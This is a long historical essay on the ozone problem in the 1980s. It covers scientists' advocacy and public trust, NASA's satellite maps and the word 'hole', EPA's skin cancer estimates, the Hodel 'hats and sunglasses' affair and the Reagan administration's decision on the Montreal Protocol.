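In the early 1980s scientists lowered their forecasts of ozone loss, and the problem came to seem milder than it had in the 1970s. By 1985 a huge loss that none of them had predicted had appeared over Antarctica. In 1994 the sociologist Stephen Zehr examined how these two embarrassments were explained in the popular and semi-popular scientific press and in congressional hearings.

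Zehr found that the accounts treated error and achievement differently. Descriptions of the earlier claims tended to leave scientists out and attribute the errors to the models then available or to nature itself. Descriptions of the hole included scientists again, as the people investigating it. He connects the earlier omission of scientists with what sociologists call an "empiricist repertoire", a way of talking in which conclusions seem to come straight from the evidence, without anyone's judgement. A mistaken forecast then discredits a model, while new measurements give people a reason to trust the scientists who made them.

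The obituary by Cicerone and colleagues, written long after Zehr's study, contains a small example. They credit Rowland and Molina with discovering the chlorine nitrate complication, but attribute the confusion that followed to an inaccurately known reaction rate and unsuitable mathematical techniques. All of this may be correct, but people also chose those techniques.

Zehr argues that such accounts helped scientists keep their authority over a potentially serious problem. He also thinks they missed a chance to remind readers that scientific conclusions normally change as research continues. A public that had learned this might have been less impressed when critics later pointed to failed forecasts. Zehr studied texts, so his evidence can show how scientists and science writers presented the errors, but not whether readers trusted them more as a result.

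### Whether advocacy reduces trust

Kevin Fay, who ran a lobby for companies that made and used CFCs, told the Los Angeles Times in 1988 that scientists guard their perceived neutrality more than anything else, and that people were bound to ask whether campaigning had coloured Rowland's judgement. Fay had an obvious interest, but his argument does not depend on his motives. Most people cannot check the chemistry, so they have to decide whether to trust the chemist. If they know what policy he wants, they have a reason to suspect that he looked for evidence to support it.

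At a White House discussion of climate change in 1997, Rowland asked, "Is it enough for a scientist simply to publish a paper?" He thought that scientists who had found a danger were responsible for doing enough to bring about action. Molina recalled that the two of them had been torn over whether to speak up, until Rowland asked who would if they did not. *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle*, a published lecture (Rowland and Molina, 2001), used the question as a motto. On this view, silence is also a choice with consequences, because other people, including manufacturers, will explain the findings if the scientists do not.

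The ozone case supports part of that reply. Two of the most important papers, in 1974 and 1985, attracted little attention until someone took the findings to a wider audience. In 1985 satellite maps brought the findings to wider attention without any call for a ban. The history therefore supports publicising a result more than recommending a policy. The argument for recommendations is more practical. Legislators who accepted the science still needed to know which uses of CFCs could be ended first, and Grundmann credits Rowland with workable proposals as the controversy developed.

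Nobody seems to have measured whether Americans trusted Rowland less because he wanted a ban, but later experiments have tested whether scientists lose trust by advocating policies. In a study published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 American adults one of six messages from a fictional climate scientist, ranging from plain information to support for a particular policy. His credibility suffered when he called for more nuclear power stations, but not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants or in any of the other messages. None of the messages affected trust in climate scientists generally. The policy he recommended seems to have mattered more than the fact that he recommended one.

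Party politics can be more damaging. In 2023 Floyd Zhang published an experiment in which he told some participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less, asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines and trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. Banning spray cans was less partisan. At a Senate hearing in 1986, the Republican John Chafee asked Rowland what he would do about CFCs if he were king. Rowland replied that he would first consult the queen, his wife Joan, who was sitting behind him.

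Viktoria Cologna and a large international team surveyed nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries and reported in 2025 that most trusted scientists and wanted them more involved in policymaking. The nuclear result suggests that people may withdraw that support when scientists recommend something they dislike. The experiments also leave out much of what Rowland faced. Participants read a single message and heard no reply to it, whereas he spoke for years against companies that could afford to answer him each time. Some AI researchers who call for limits on their own field now speak against companies that can afford to do the same.

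## NASA's maps and the word "hole", 1985 to 1987

The British paper of May 1985 reported ozone readings from two Antarctic stations. NASA's maps, made from satellite data, covered the whole continent. Viewers could take them in at a glance and easily mistake them for photographs. By the time governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, television audiences in several countries had seen the maps and journalists routinely wrote about a "hole".

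### From readings to a picture

The Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) flew on NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite from 1978. It measured ultraviolet sunlight coming back up from the Earth, which is weaker where there is more ozone to absorb it. A program then estimated the ozone at each spot by comparing the measurement with 21 standard profiles of ozone by height. The instrument produced about 140,000 readings a day, each for a single location.

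*A visual history of the ozone hole* (Grevsmühl, 2017) describes how scientists at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland turned these numbers into an image. They drew contour lines joining places with equal amounts of ozone, as hiking maps do for places of equal height. They grouped the values into a few wide ranges and gave each a "false colour", one that no eye or camera would see. On the map for 1 October 1983, the first that NASA presented, light blue stood for high ozone and yellow and red for severe loss.

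The colours were arbitrary, and NASA changed them more than once. Grevsmühl and Briday (2023), in *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy*, found two colour schemes in the agency's time-lapse films of 1985 to 1987, both using blue and violet for the lowest values. NASA's current yearly series again shows the hole in red and yellow.

The width of the ranges matters more than the colours. Suppose 11 readings lie in a line across Antarctica, each differing from the next by 20 Dobson units. The table shows them coloured in two ways. In the narrow version, each range covers 20 units, and the numbers 1 to 6 stand for shades of grey from lightest to darkest. In the wide version, green covers 220 to 320 units and purple covers 120 up to 220.

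| Ozone (units) | 290 | 270 | 250 | 230 | 210 | 190 | 210 | 230 | 250 | 270 | 290 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Wide ranges | green | green | green | green | purple | purple | purple | green | green | green | green |

Narrow ranges show a gradual darkening towards the centre, while wide ranges turn the same numbers into a purple patch with a sharp edge. That edge falls between 230 and 210 units, where the drop is no bigger than anywhere else in the row, yet readings of 290 and 230 are the same colour. The size of the patch also depends on where the map-maker sets the boundary. At 240 units, five of the 11 readings would be purple, and at 200 only one would be.

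The colouring explains less of the hole's appearance than the example suggests. Ozone changes quickly at the edge of the polar vortex, whose winds keep the ozone-poor air inside, so even a map with narrow ranges would show a fairly abrupt border. Colour also can't create a trend if the ranges stay the same from year to year. The choice of colours doesn't affect the ozone values themselves, and the lowest monthly average for October fell by about 40 per cent between 1979 and 1985.

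NASA's scientists made the trend visible by printing small maps side by side, one for each year. The designer Edward Tufte calls such a series "small multiples". Because the layout and colours never vary, the reader notices only changes in the data. In late 1985 Mark Schoeberl, a NASA scientist, used an automatic camera to turn the daily maps into a film. Viewers could watch the low-ozone area spread, rotate and shrink over one spring.

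The maps showed half the globe from directly above the South Pole. Grevsmühl and Briday argue that this view reminded people of photographs of the whole Earth from space, especially the "Blue Marble" picture taken by the Apollo 17 astronauts in 1972. French television news showed the two kinds of image together several times in 1986. The resemblance may have made the maps more convincing, but it could also lead viewers to think a camera had photographed a dark gap in the sky.

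TOMS needed sunlight to measure ozone, so its maps sometimes had blank areas where it was polar night. For NASA's later *Ozone Visualization Comparison*, staff made two versions of an animation from 1999 data. One left the gaps in, for a speaker with time to explain them. The other filled them with estimates from neighbouring values, for a news audience that might see the film for 20 or 30 seconds. Without an explanation, viewers could have mistaken the gaps for the ozone hole, so the filled version was less likely to mislead them.

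The British team had also thought about the visual effect of its graph. Grevsmühl found that an early draft by Jonathan Shanklin had a much longer time axis, which made the fall in ozone look gentle. The published version shortened the axis, so the fall looked steeper. But the graph still showed ozone at only one place, and readers had to know the normal level for October before the fall could worry them.

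### Where the hole begins

A fixed boundary of 220 Dobson units lets scientists measure the hole's area in square kilometres and compare one year with another. The historical reason for choosing 220, that nobody had observed lower values before 1979, slightly oversimplifies the record. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Bhartia and McPeters (2018) mention satellite readings of about 200 units over Antarctica as early as 1970, though at the time nobody knew whether to believe them. Both worked on NASA's ozone data in the 1980s.

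Whether an area has an ozone hole depends on the definition. The physicist Qing-Bin Lu counts any area that has lost more than 25 per cent of its undisturbed ozone as a hole, and by that definition he has announced one over the tropics. Other scientists dispute his claim. According to the magazine Geographical, Lu accepts that there is no tropical hole by the usual definition, because ozone there stays above 220 units.

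### The flagged readings

According to a well-known story, NASA missed the hole because its software discarded readings that seemed impossibly low, and the agency's scientists recovered them only after the British had published. The Lawrence Hall of Science, a science centre in California, still teaches this version in an online course chapter, *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*.

The software flagged readings below 180 units as doubtful but did not delete them, and NASA staff noticed the flags almost a year before the British paper appeared. Richard McPeters explained this to the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim, who had heard the story from colleagues but could find nobody able to document it. Pukelsheim published McPeters's reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990).

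Satellite data processing was running about nine months late, so the team did not reach the October 1983 readings until mid-1984. The number of readings flagged for low ozone then rose suddenly. The team first suspected the instrument, which was in its sixth year although NASA had designed it to last one. The only ground readings available for comparison came from the South Pole station, which had reported about 300 units while the satellite showed less than 180. The station's readings were wrong because its observers had used the wrong wavelengths, but nobody at Goddard knew that yet. Halley's readings would have settled the matter, but the British did not send them to the international archive in Canada.

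In October 1984 the South Pole station sent new readings, which agreed with the satellite's. That December the NASA team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference in Prague the following August. To map such low values, the team had to extend the standard profiles downwards, since the lowest contained 200 units. The numbers on the first maps were therefore somewhat inaccurate, but later reprocessing gave much the same pattern.

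This account comes from people who were defending their own work, and Joseph Farman remembered things differently. He said in an oral history interview that the program had flagged about 70 per cent of the October data and that nobody was looking. He thought NASA had learned of the British measurements by about January 1985. But Gavin Schmidt (2017) posted the summary that the team submitted for Prague in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, and the December date would put it before the month Farman gives. Schmidt, a climate scientist who had often told the standard story himself, concludes that the delay was due more to poor communication between research groups than to blind trust in an algorithm.

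Shanklin's letter to NASA in October 1983, asking about low readings at Halley, is one example of poor communication. He sent it to the agency's centre at Wallops Island, which flew balloons and rockets but did not run the satellite's ozone instruments. An official there replied that he had forwarded it to a colleague, and Bhartia and McPeters know of no record that it went any further. Even if Goddard had received the letter at once, it would have had no data for that October until the following summer. Shanklin also remembers writing to California and getting no answer, but that seems to have been a separate letter.

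McPeters traced the mistaken story to the American television series *Nova*. An interviewer asked one of his colleagues why NASA had not found the hole first, and the colleague, who had not been directly involved in processing the data, gave the wrong answer. *Nova* may therefore have started the most durable myth about the maps, which it also brought to a large audience.

### From Prague to the evening news

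In Prague in August 1985, Pawan Bhartia showed the map for 1 October 1983. He also showed others, including two for 3 October, four years apart, which showed a large loss over Antarctica and no obvious change nearer the equator. Later that month, many of the leading ozone researchers met in Salzburg at a conference that Donald Heath of NASA had organised. When Watson met Farman at the American embassy in London in October, Adrian Tuck of the British Meteorological Office told Farman that the maps confirmed the British result.

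The first map known to have reached the general public appeared with Walter Sullivan's article in the *New York Times* on 7 November. Bhartia and McPeters write that Rowland borrowed it from Heath and passed it to the newspaper, but Grevsmühl and Briday write that Heath supplied it. The map was in black and white, with shading that darkened towards a black centre. Its scale showed how thick the ozone would be as a separate layer at ground level, which was less than 0.19 centimetres (190 Dobson units) in the middle, so readers could see that the ozone was thin without knowing any chemistry.

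Bhartia told Hansen (2012), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, that after his talk in Prague "all hell broke loose, particularly in the media". The newspaper coverage does not support this. Sullivan's article appeared more than two months after the talk, on an inside page, and American national papers published almost nothing else about ozone that year.

Television probably did more than print to make the maps familiar. Most newspapers still printed in black and white, but by the end of 1984 two-thirds of French households had a colour set. Grevsmühl and Briday searched French, German, Swiss and American television archives and found that the animations played a role from late 1985, in programmes including news bulletins, popular-science series and an American children's programme. The French channel Antenne 2 used the animations in its news on 21 and 22 October 1986. *Nova* broadcast its film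 "The Hole in the Sky" in the United States on 24 February 1987, and Channel 4 showed it in Britain on 3 September, less than two weeks before the treaty.

Some programmes tried to connect the hole over Antarctica with ozone above their own viewers. On Swiss television in March 1987, the meteorologist Jörg Kachelmann followed the story of the hole with a graph showing that ozone had also declined above Arosa, a Swiss resort where scientists had measured it since 1926. This was fairer than implying that the hole might drift over Switzerland, because it gave viewers evidence of the smaller loss overhead.

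However, few different maps were published before the treaty. Grevsmühl and Briday put the number of different images and animations in those two years at no more than a handful, although broadcasters repeated some of them often. *New Scientist* carried many articles on ozone between May 1985 and mid-September 1987 and consistently favoured a strict treaty, but it printed no picture of the hole. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, put a photograph of an Antarctic ice shelf on its cover in August 1987 and did not use a map until November.

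Grevsmühl dates an ozone cover of *Der Spiegel* to August 1987, just before the treaty, but he may mean the Cologne cathedral cover of summer 1986. The cover that Schröder says alarmed West Germans came out after the treaty.

The journalist Debora MacKenzie reviewed the *Nova* film for *New Scientist* on the day of its British broadcast, and thought the hole was the wrong picture to show. She complained that the film began with an Antarctic oddity that might have nothing to do with CFCs, when scientists understood much better how CFCs were thinning ozone over the rest of the world. She suggested that the hole's chief merit was as "a wonderful excuse for penguin shots". CFCs did turn out to cause the hole, but she had a point about emphasis, because viewers who remembered only Antarctica had missed the ozone loss where they lived.

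### The word "hole"

The title of Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin's paper included the phrase "large losses of total ozone". Sullivan's article seems to have been the first published use of "hole" for the Antarctic loss, although its headline mentioned only a low ozone level. Schmidt credits Rowland with coining the term some months earlier. Grevsmühl and Briday think that either Rowland or Heath suggested it to Sullivan. Farman recalled a NASA press release and a question from a Washington reporter, and said that "no-one quite owns up to it". These people were all looking at the same map, so more than one of them may have thought of the word.

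The word caught on within a year. In July 1986 the *New York Times* used "Hole in ozone over South Pole" in a headline. That October the Los Angeles Times (1986) referred to the hole's annual appearance with no sign that readers would find the phrase strange. The article was about Susan Solomon's expedition, which had measured a 40 per cent fall in ozone within a month.

People who had heard of a "hole" knew what to look for in a contour map, and seeing the map gave them little reason to question the word. Grevsmühl argues in *The Creation of Global Imaginaries* that the word and the map together turned a local finding into a risk for the whole planet. A hole in something that protects people is also easy to understand, which is why the sociologist Sheldon Ungar later used it as an example of a familiar image that carries a scientific claim to the public.

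The word "hole" is wrong in several ways besides implying that no ozone is left. It suggests a natural edge, but scientists chose the line that marks this one. The Antarctic thinning also comes each spring and is gone by summer, whereas a hole lasts until somebody repairs it. Because the word suggests an opening, many people came to believe that heat enters there. It also doesn't indicate the cause. Grevsmühl points out that the British graph at least plotted CFCs beside ozone, while none of NASA's maps showed the gases or the countries that released them.

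### The maps and the negotiators

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, wrote in his memoir that the delegates deliberately ignored the Antarctic hole because no theory could explain it. Edward Parson, who studied the negotiations, found all the records consistent with the claim that negotiators "did not consider the Antarctic ozone hole". The negotiators worked instead from computer models that forecast average global ozone loss.

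They had good reason to be cautious. In 1985 and 1986 researchers were still debating three explanations: chlorine from CFCs, winds carrying ozone-poor air up from below, and the cycle of solar activity. If a treaty had rested on the hole and winds had turned out to be the cause, its opponents could have attacked the whole agreement. A separate problem was that satellite data disagreed with readings from the ground. A panel that Watson set up in 1986 concluded that TOMS readings had shown too much ozone loss, but only after the treaty.

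The evidence that chlorine was destroying ozone became strong during 1987. In May, researchers from the State University of New York at Stony Brook described their measurements as the strongest clues yet that CFCs were responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' news column *The Nation* (1987). At the end of July they wrote in *Nature* that there was "little doubt" about chlorine's role. The most persuasive measurements, made in Antarctica during the southern spring, showed chlorine rising as ozone fell. Scientists announced them on 30 September, two weeks after the treaty, and the Los Angeles Times reported them the next day in *Antarctica’s Ozone Shield Shrinks to Thinnest Ever*.

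Grevsmühl and Briday accept that the official talks left the hole out, but they argue that the pictures reached the delegates informally. They rely largely on interviews by Grundmann. One delegate told him that Watson had shown pictures of the hole at the start of the negotiations in Montreal. The delegate compared the effect to a trial in which the judge tells the jurors to disregard something they have just heard, but they cannot forget it. Watson told Grundmann that the size of the hole and its return every year had impressed the delegates, especially those from the European Community. The political scientist Karen Litfin also believes that the hole created "a sense of crisis" among the people involved.

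These accounts do not directly contradict Parson. Delegates who had agreed not to use the hole as an argument were unlikely to cite it in their papers, so its absence from the record is weak evidence that it had no influence on them. The interviews are good evidence that delegates saw the maps, but much weaker evidence that the maps changed what any government agreed to, since people can vividly remember a picture they never acted on.

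The witnesses also had some stake in their versions. Watson was describing the success of his own presentations. Benedick presents the treaty as a triumph of foresight because governments acted on theory before they had proof, and that would be less remarkable if a frightening map had persuaded them. In 2012 Bhartia told Hansen that the discovery of the hole led to the Montreal Protocol and that policymakers had needed little persuasion after seeing a picture. But six years later he and McPeters wrote that the signing was "arguably" not directly influenced by the hole, although the discovery had greatly helped the public and policymakers to accept the phase-out.

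If the maps affected the treaty, they probably did so by influencing the European Community. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries were pressing for international controls before anyone had seen a map, so the pictures can at most have strengthened their resolve. The Community, Japan and the Soviet Union had resisted. Watson's memory of the European delegates is therefore the most useful testimony, but it would need support from European documents of 1987 showing that officials changed their position partly because of the maps. Grevsmühl and Briday provide no such documents, and they call the influence of the images important but impossible to quantify.

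They also propose that the images worked through public pressure from the news, but the evidence for this is weaker. Negotiators may have known that voters had seen the animations, but few images were circulating and nobody seems to have measured how audiences reacted to them. Publications could also argue for a strict treaty without printing a map, as *New Scientist* did. Bhartia's later account fits the dates better than his earlier one. In September 1987 delegates had seen a picture of the ozone loss, but its cause was still officially unresolved. The delegates who met in London in 1990 to end CFC production knew the cause.

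## Skin cancer, cataracts and the "hats and sunglasses" affair

NASA's maps showed where ozone was thin, but not what its loss would do to the human body. Warnings that ozone loss could cause skin cancer had begun 14 years earlier.

### From supersonic airliners to the Clean Air Act

In March 1971 James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona, told a committee of Congress that a fleet of supersonic airliners would thin the ozone layer and cause thousands of extra skin cancers a year in the United States. Supporters of the aircraft mocked him because he studied reports of flying saucers. Congress stopped funding the American airliner that month, mainly because of its cost and noise, so his forecast probably changed few votes. But he had tied the ozone layer to a disease everyone had heard of, and government-funded researchers spent the next few years trying to quantify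 the connection. By the time Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis in 1974, others had already worked out why ozone loss would matter to health.

Health became a legal test in 1977, when Congress added a section on ozone to the Clean Air Act. A State Department paper attached to Benedick (1987), *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, quotes the test, which required the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to propose controls on any substance whose effect on the stratosphere "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued EPA over CFCs, and a court order then required the agency to propose a decision by a fixed date in 1987. EPA needed an estimate of the harm to make that decision, whether or not the public ever heard of it.

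EPA staff finished a five-volume risk assessment in late 1986, and a panel of outside experts under the immunologist Margaret Kripke reviewed it. Lee Thomas, the head of EPA, described the panel's verdict in draft testimony held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330* (1987), a folder from the White House domestic policy staff. The panel supported the main argument but warned that researchers had done little work on many of the effects, and that nobody could quantify the risks other than skin cancer. Damage to crops, fish and the immune system might have mattered more, but skin cancer dominated the official case partly because the agency could quantify it.

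### The agency's estimates

EPA produced several totals within a few months. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion* gives the preliminary one, from November 1986. The later ones come from a May 1987 draft statement by EPA official Eileen Claussen for a Senate hearing. All cover only the United States.

| Estimate | Assumption about CFCs | Skin cancers | Deaths |
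|---|---|---|---|
| November 1986, to 2075 | Emissions keep growing at recent rates | 40 million extra | 800,000 extra |
| May 1987, people alive or born by 2075 | Use grows 2.5 per cent a year, no controls | 105 million extra | 2 million extra |
| May 1987, same people | World production frozen | 92 million avoided | 1.8 million avoided |
| May 1987, same people | World production halved | 97 million avoided | 1.9 million avoided |

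The total more than doubled in six months, but the two estimates may not have counted the same people. Someone born in 2070 could develop a skin cancer in 2140, which a count ending in 2075 would miss. The estimates also depended heavily on the assumed growth in CFC use, because use growing at 2.5 per cent a year doubles every 28 years. According to RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, a campaign newsletter, EPA said cutting CFC use would lower the projected risks by 90 per cent, while faster growth would raise them fourfold. Claussen advised the senators to treat her numbers with some caution.

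The estimates covered deaths up to the year 2165, according to a memorandum that the Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet committee for domestic affairs, sent to President Reagan in June 1987. Spread evenly over those 178 years, 2 million deaths come to about 11,000 a year. Skin cancer was then killing about 9,000 Americans a year, so the extra deaths would have more than doubled the toll. More of them would have come in later years, because CFC use was expected to keep growing and cancers take decades to develop, and most of the victims would have been people not yet born in 1987.

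In his memoir, Benedick later gave higher figures from the agency: more than 150 million extra skin cancers, more than 3 million deaths and 18 million extra cataracts, again among Americans alive or born by 2075. Writers often quote one set or the other as the EPA estimate, though the agency revised its projections throughout 1987.

### A 5 per cent loss, worked through

The path from ozone to cancer has two steps. The first uses the amplification factor of about 1.2 for skin-burning ultraviolet. If ozone falls by 5 per cent and stays there:

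UV: 0.95^−1.2 ≈ 1.063, a rise of about 6 per cent

The second step needs a figure for how strongly cancer responds to ultraviolet. In 1991 a panel of the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that a lasting 10 per cent loss of ozone would raise the number of non-melanoma skin cancers by 26 per cent. These are the common types, basal cell and squamous cell cancer, which doctors can usually cure. Since a 10 per cent loss means about 13 per cent more burning ultraviolet, cases must rise roughly as ultraviolet to the power of 1.8. For the 5 per cent loss:

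Cases: 1.063^1.8 ≈ 1.12, a rise of about 12 per cent

Americans were developing more than 400,000 non-melanoma skin cancers a year in the mid-1980s, according to a White House budget office fact sheet in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). A rise of 12 per cent would eventually add about 48,000 cases a year. The sheet also gives about 4,000 deaths a year from these cancers, so deaths would rise by around 480 a year if they rose by the same percentage as cases. They might rise faster, because squamous cell cancer causes at least three-quarters of the deaths and responds more strongly to ultraviolet.

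Newspapers used a simpler rule. The Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer* says that each 1 per cent of ozone lost would cause 20,000 more skin cancers a year in the United States. By that rule, a 5 per cent loss would cause 100,000 more a year, about twice the result above. The budget office's sheet gave wide ranges. For men in San Francisco, it estimated that a 2 per cent loss would cause 2.1 to 7.2 per cent more basal cell cancers and 3.2 to 11.7 per cent more squamous cell cancers. The newspaper's rule is near the top of these ranges, and the calculation here is towards the middle.

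All these figures are also based on the assumption that people will go on spending as much time in the sun, in the same kind of clothes. The budget office noted that changes in behaviour during the twentieth century had tended to increase skin cancer, and that further changes could therefore reduce it.

### Melanoma, cataracts and the delay

Melanoma is much rarer than the other skin cancers but much more dangerous. In 1985 it caused 25,000 cases and 5,000 deaths in the United States. EPA estimated that each 1 per cent of ozone lost would increase cases by 1 to 2 per cent and deaths by 0.8 to 1.5 per cent. These estimates were less certain than their narrow ranges suggest, because they assumed that the kind of ultraviolet ozone absorbs is a main cause of melanoma, and the evidence for that was indirect.

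Non-melanoma cancers, especially the squamous cell type, follow a person's total exposure fairly closely, but melanoma does not. Some studies had found no link between its frequency and latitude, and people who worked outdoors had lower rates than office workers. This may be because occasional severe burns, particularly in childhood, do more harm than steady exposure. If so, a forecaster would need to know how ozone loss affects severe burns, not just the yearly dose. Longer-wave ultraviolet, which ozone hardly absorbs, may also contribute to melanoma, and the more it contributes, the less ozone loss would affect melanoma rates.

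Cataracts, a clouding of the lens of the eye, are even harder to link to ultraviolet. Most people who live long enough get some clouding, with or without much sun, and only some types of cataract seem to depend on ultraviolet. The eye also receives a different dose from the skin, because brows and eyelids shade the lens from the sun overhead, while water and snow reflect light into it from below. One of the best studies, of fishermen on Chesapeake Bay, found that doubling lifetime exposure raised the risk of one type by 60 per cent, but it appeared at the end of 1988, after the treaty. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) nonetheless gave cataracts their own dose-response coefficients and monetary value, along with damage to crops, aquatic life and plastics.

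This harm appears only after several delays. CFCs take years to rise to the stratosphere, and the budget office put their lifetime in the atmosphere at 75 to 100 years. Skin then accumulates damage over decades before most cancers develop, so someone exposed as a child in 1990 might not develop a tumour until 2040. Government could not wait for cancer cases to confirm the forecast, because by then the ozone loss that caused them would have been under way for half a century.

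### The cost-benefit analysis

*Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987), a one-page memo of 15 May 1987, used EPA's figures to compare the costs and benefits of the draft treaty. Thomas Moore sat on the three-member Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the president. The draft would freeze CFC production, then cut it by 20 per cent and later by another 30 per cent.

He calculated that the freeze and the 20 per cent cut would prevent 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive or born by 2075, and that the further cut would prevent 78,700. He valued preventing the first group of deaths at about $1.3 trillion and the second at $106 billion. Both sums work out at roughly $1.3 million a death, discounted because most of the deaths lay far in the future. The highest estimate of the cost of the freeze and the 20 per cent cut was $13 billion, so benefits exceeded costs by about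 100 to 1.

Moore and Claussen both relied on EPA's assessment, but Moore counted little more than half as many avoided deaths as Claussen, even though Claussen's figure was for a weaker policy, a simple freeze. Claussen assumed that the whole world would comply, and Moore may not have. The conclusion hardly depends on who was right, because even if Moore had counted ten times too many deaths, the benefits would still have been ten times the costs. He also left out non-fatal cancers, cataracts and all damage to nature.

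The discount rate could have made more difference. At 5 per cent a year, a death a century away counts for less than a hundredth of a death today, and at 2 per cent it counts for about a seventh. The right rate depends on what people owe to those born later, which no fact about ozone can settle. DeCanio, who had worked as an economist at the CEA, writes in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) that officials recognised at the time that such ethical questions were essential to the analysis.

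The result was persuasive partly because of who had produced it. In *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987), talking points for a meeting with Reagan on 18 June, the Council of Economic Advisers' economists said that they had begun as sceptics and that environmentalists had too often cried wolf. The economists now supported a strong treaty, and the first danger they listed was avoidable deaths from skin cancer. Benedick recalled that the analysis dismayed opponents of the treaty and swayed some officials who had stayed out of the debate.

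Moore's figures assumed that nobody would change their behaviour to avoid the sun. In papers for the cabinet council's meeting on 20 May, CEA economists addressed the objection that people could cover up. They argued that people value being able to go outdoors freely, so having to protect themselves all the time would itself be a large loss. They had prepared this reply more than a week before the public heard of the hats-and-sunglasses argument.

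### Hats and sunglasses

Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, attended that meeting. On Friday 29 May the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had suggested a campaign to get people to wear hats, sunglasses and sun cream, as a possible alternative to curbing CFCs. Some later accounts date the affair to 1986, but the documents show that it happened in 1987. The White House list of participants for 20 May 1987 includes Hodel, and *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese* (Negroponte, 1987), a State Department memo written on the day the story broke, has both articles attached.

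Environmental groups called for Hodel's resignation within hours and nicknamed his idea the "Ray-Ban Plan". A spokesman for Ray-Ban's maker offered to make him a distributor. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council told a hastily arranged news conference, "Animals, crops, fish and wildlife aren't going to wear hats and sunglasses." A White House official said the proposal was not a serious option. In the Los Angeles Times' *Hodel and the Ozone Layer* (1987), a reader compared Hodel's idea to blaming urban crime on a shortage of bulletproof vests.

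The cartoonist Herbert Block (Herblock) drew the plan in action for the *Washington Post* in June, and newspapers across the country reprinted the cartoon. *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration*, a commentary on it, describes a scene of crops, farm animals, people enjoying themselves and a boy fishing. A second caption advises that in a nuclear war one should just dig a hole. Readers probably remembered that a Reagan Defense Department official had said in the early 1980s that Americans could survive a nuclear attack in holes covered with doors and earth. The joke made Hodel's remark look like another case of the government telling citizens to look after themselves.

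Hodel has consistently denied making the remark, and his defenders blame the leak on the State Department, which opposed his position. At the time his spokesman was less categorical. He said he did not know Hodel's exact words, did not deny that Hodel had stressed self-protection, and insisted that it was only one of several options the president ought to see. TIME's *Environment*, a short item published soon afterwards, went further than the first reports, saying that Hodel had recommended against signing any agreement and had suggested hats and sunglasses instead. That is hard to reconcile with the council's paper for the May meeting, which records that the agencies agreed on a freeze.

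There is therefore fairly good evidence that Hodel raised self-protection in some form, but little to show that he offered it as a complete substitute for a treaty. The council still raised the idea after the ridicule, in more careful language. In its memorandum to Reagan on 18 June, it wrote that some scientists thought the forecasts left out future medical and "behavioral changes", and it promised to look at "non-regulatory options".

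### What can be known about Reagan's decision

The documents directly show one effect of the leak. Negroponte, an assistant secretary of state, cited the two articles when he urged George Shultz, the Secretary of State, to send a letter of protest to the council's chairman, Attorney General Edwin Meese. He warned that the opponents' proposals would make the administration look less serious about ozone than the Europeans. Shultz sent the letter on 1 June and asked that the matter go to the president if the council could not agree. But Negroponte had other reasons for concern, including that the May meeting had settled nothing, and he might well have asked for the letter even without the newspaper story.

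On 5 June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a treaty that would cut CFCs by at least half. Govinfo's *Ozone*, an index to the Congressional Record, lists a letter from Hodel on ozone depletion and one from Kripke on skin cancer in that day's record. The vote came a week after the leak, but bills for much larger cuts were already before both houses, and support for controls was too broad for the leak alone to explain.

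Reagan met the council on 18 June and wrote in his diary that evening, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled the option that State and EPA preferred on every question that divided them from Hodel's department. The most contested question was the later 30 per cent cut, which only State and EPA wanted to take effect automatically unless the parties voted to reverse it. Six other agencies wanted the parties to vote for it first, and three, including Interior, wanted no further cut scheduled.

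It is doubtful that the cancer figures decided the matter. By Moore's count, the disputed cut accounted for only about 7 per cent of the deaths that the draft treaty would prevent. EPA expected the freeze, which every agency already agreed on, to prevent most of them. The figures may have made doubters more willing to accept a treaty, but they gave much weaker support for the cut that Reagan had to decide on.

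The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a commentary published with the declassified papers, calls Reagan's change of mind something of a mystery. It gives weight to Shultz's intervention and the CEA analysis. The commentary on Herblock's cartoon says it probably helped, but offers no evidence that Reagan saw or mentioned it.

A more personal explanation is that Reagan had had skin cancer himself. TIME suggests that environmental questions became personal for him around this time, and the National Security Archive notes that doctors removed skin cancers from him in 1985 and 1987. The second operation was at the end of July 1987, five weeks after he had initialled the options, so only the first could have influenced him. It is plausible that having had skin cancer made him take the forecasts more seriously, but he did not say so in anything he wrote in June.

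### Why cancer persuades, and what it suggests doing

In 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised a decade of research on how people judge hazards. They rate a risk as more serious when they dread it, when they cannot control it, and when its effects are delayed or invisible. Cancer from ozone loss met all of these conditions, though most skin cancers are curable. The danger also needed little explanation, because nearly everyone had been sunburned and knew somebody who had had cancer, even if few people knew what a chlorine atom did in the stratosphere. Susan Solomon explained the message's success in much the same way.

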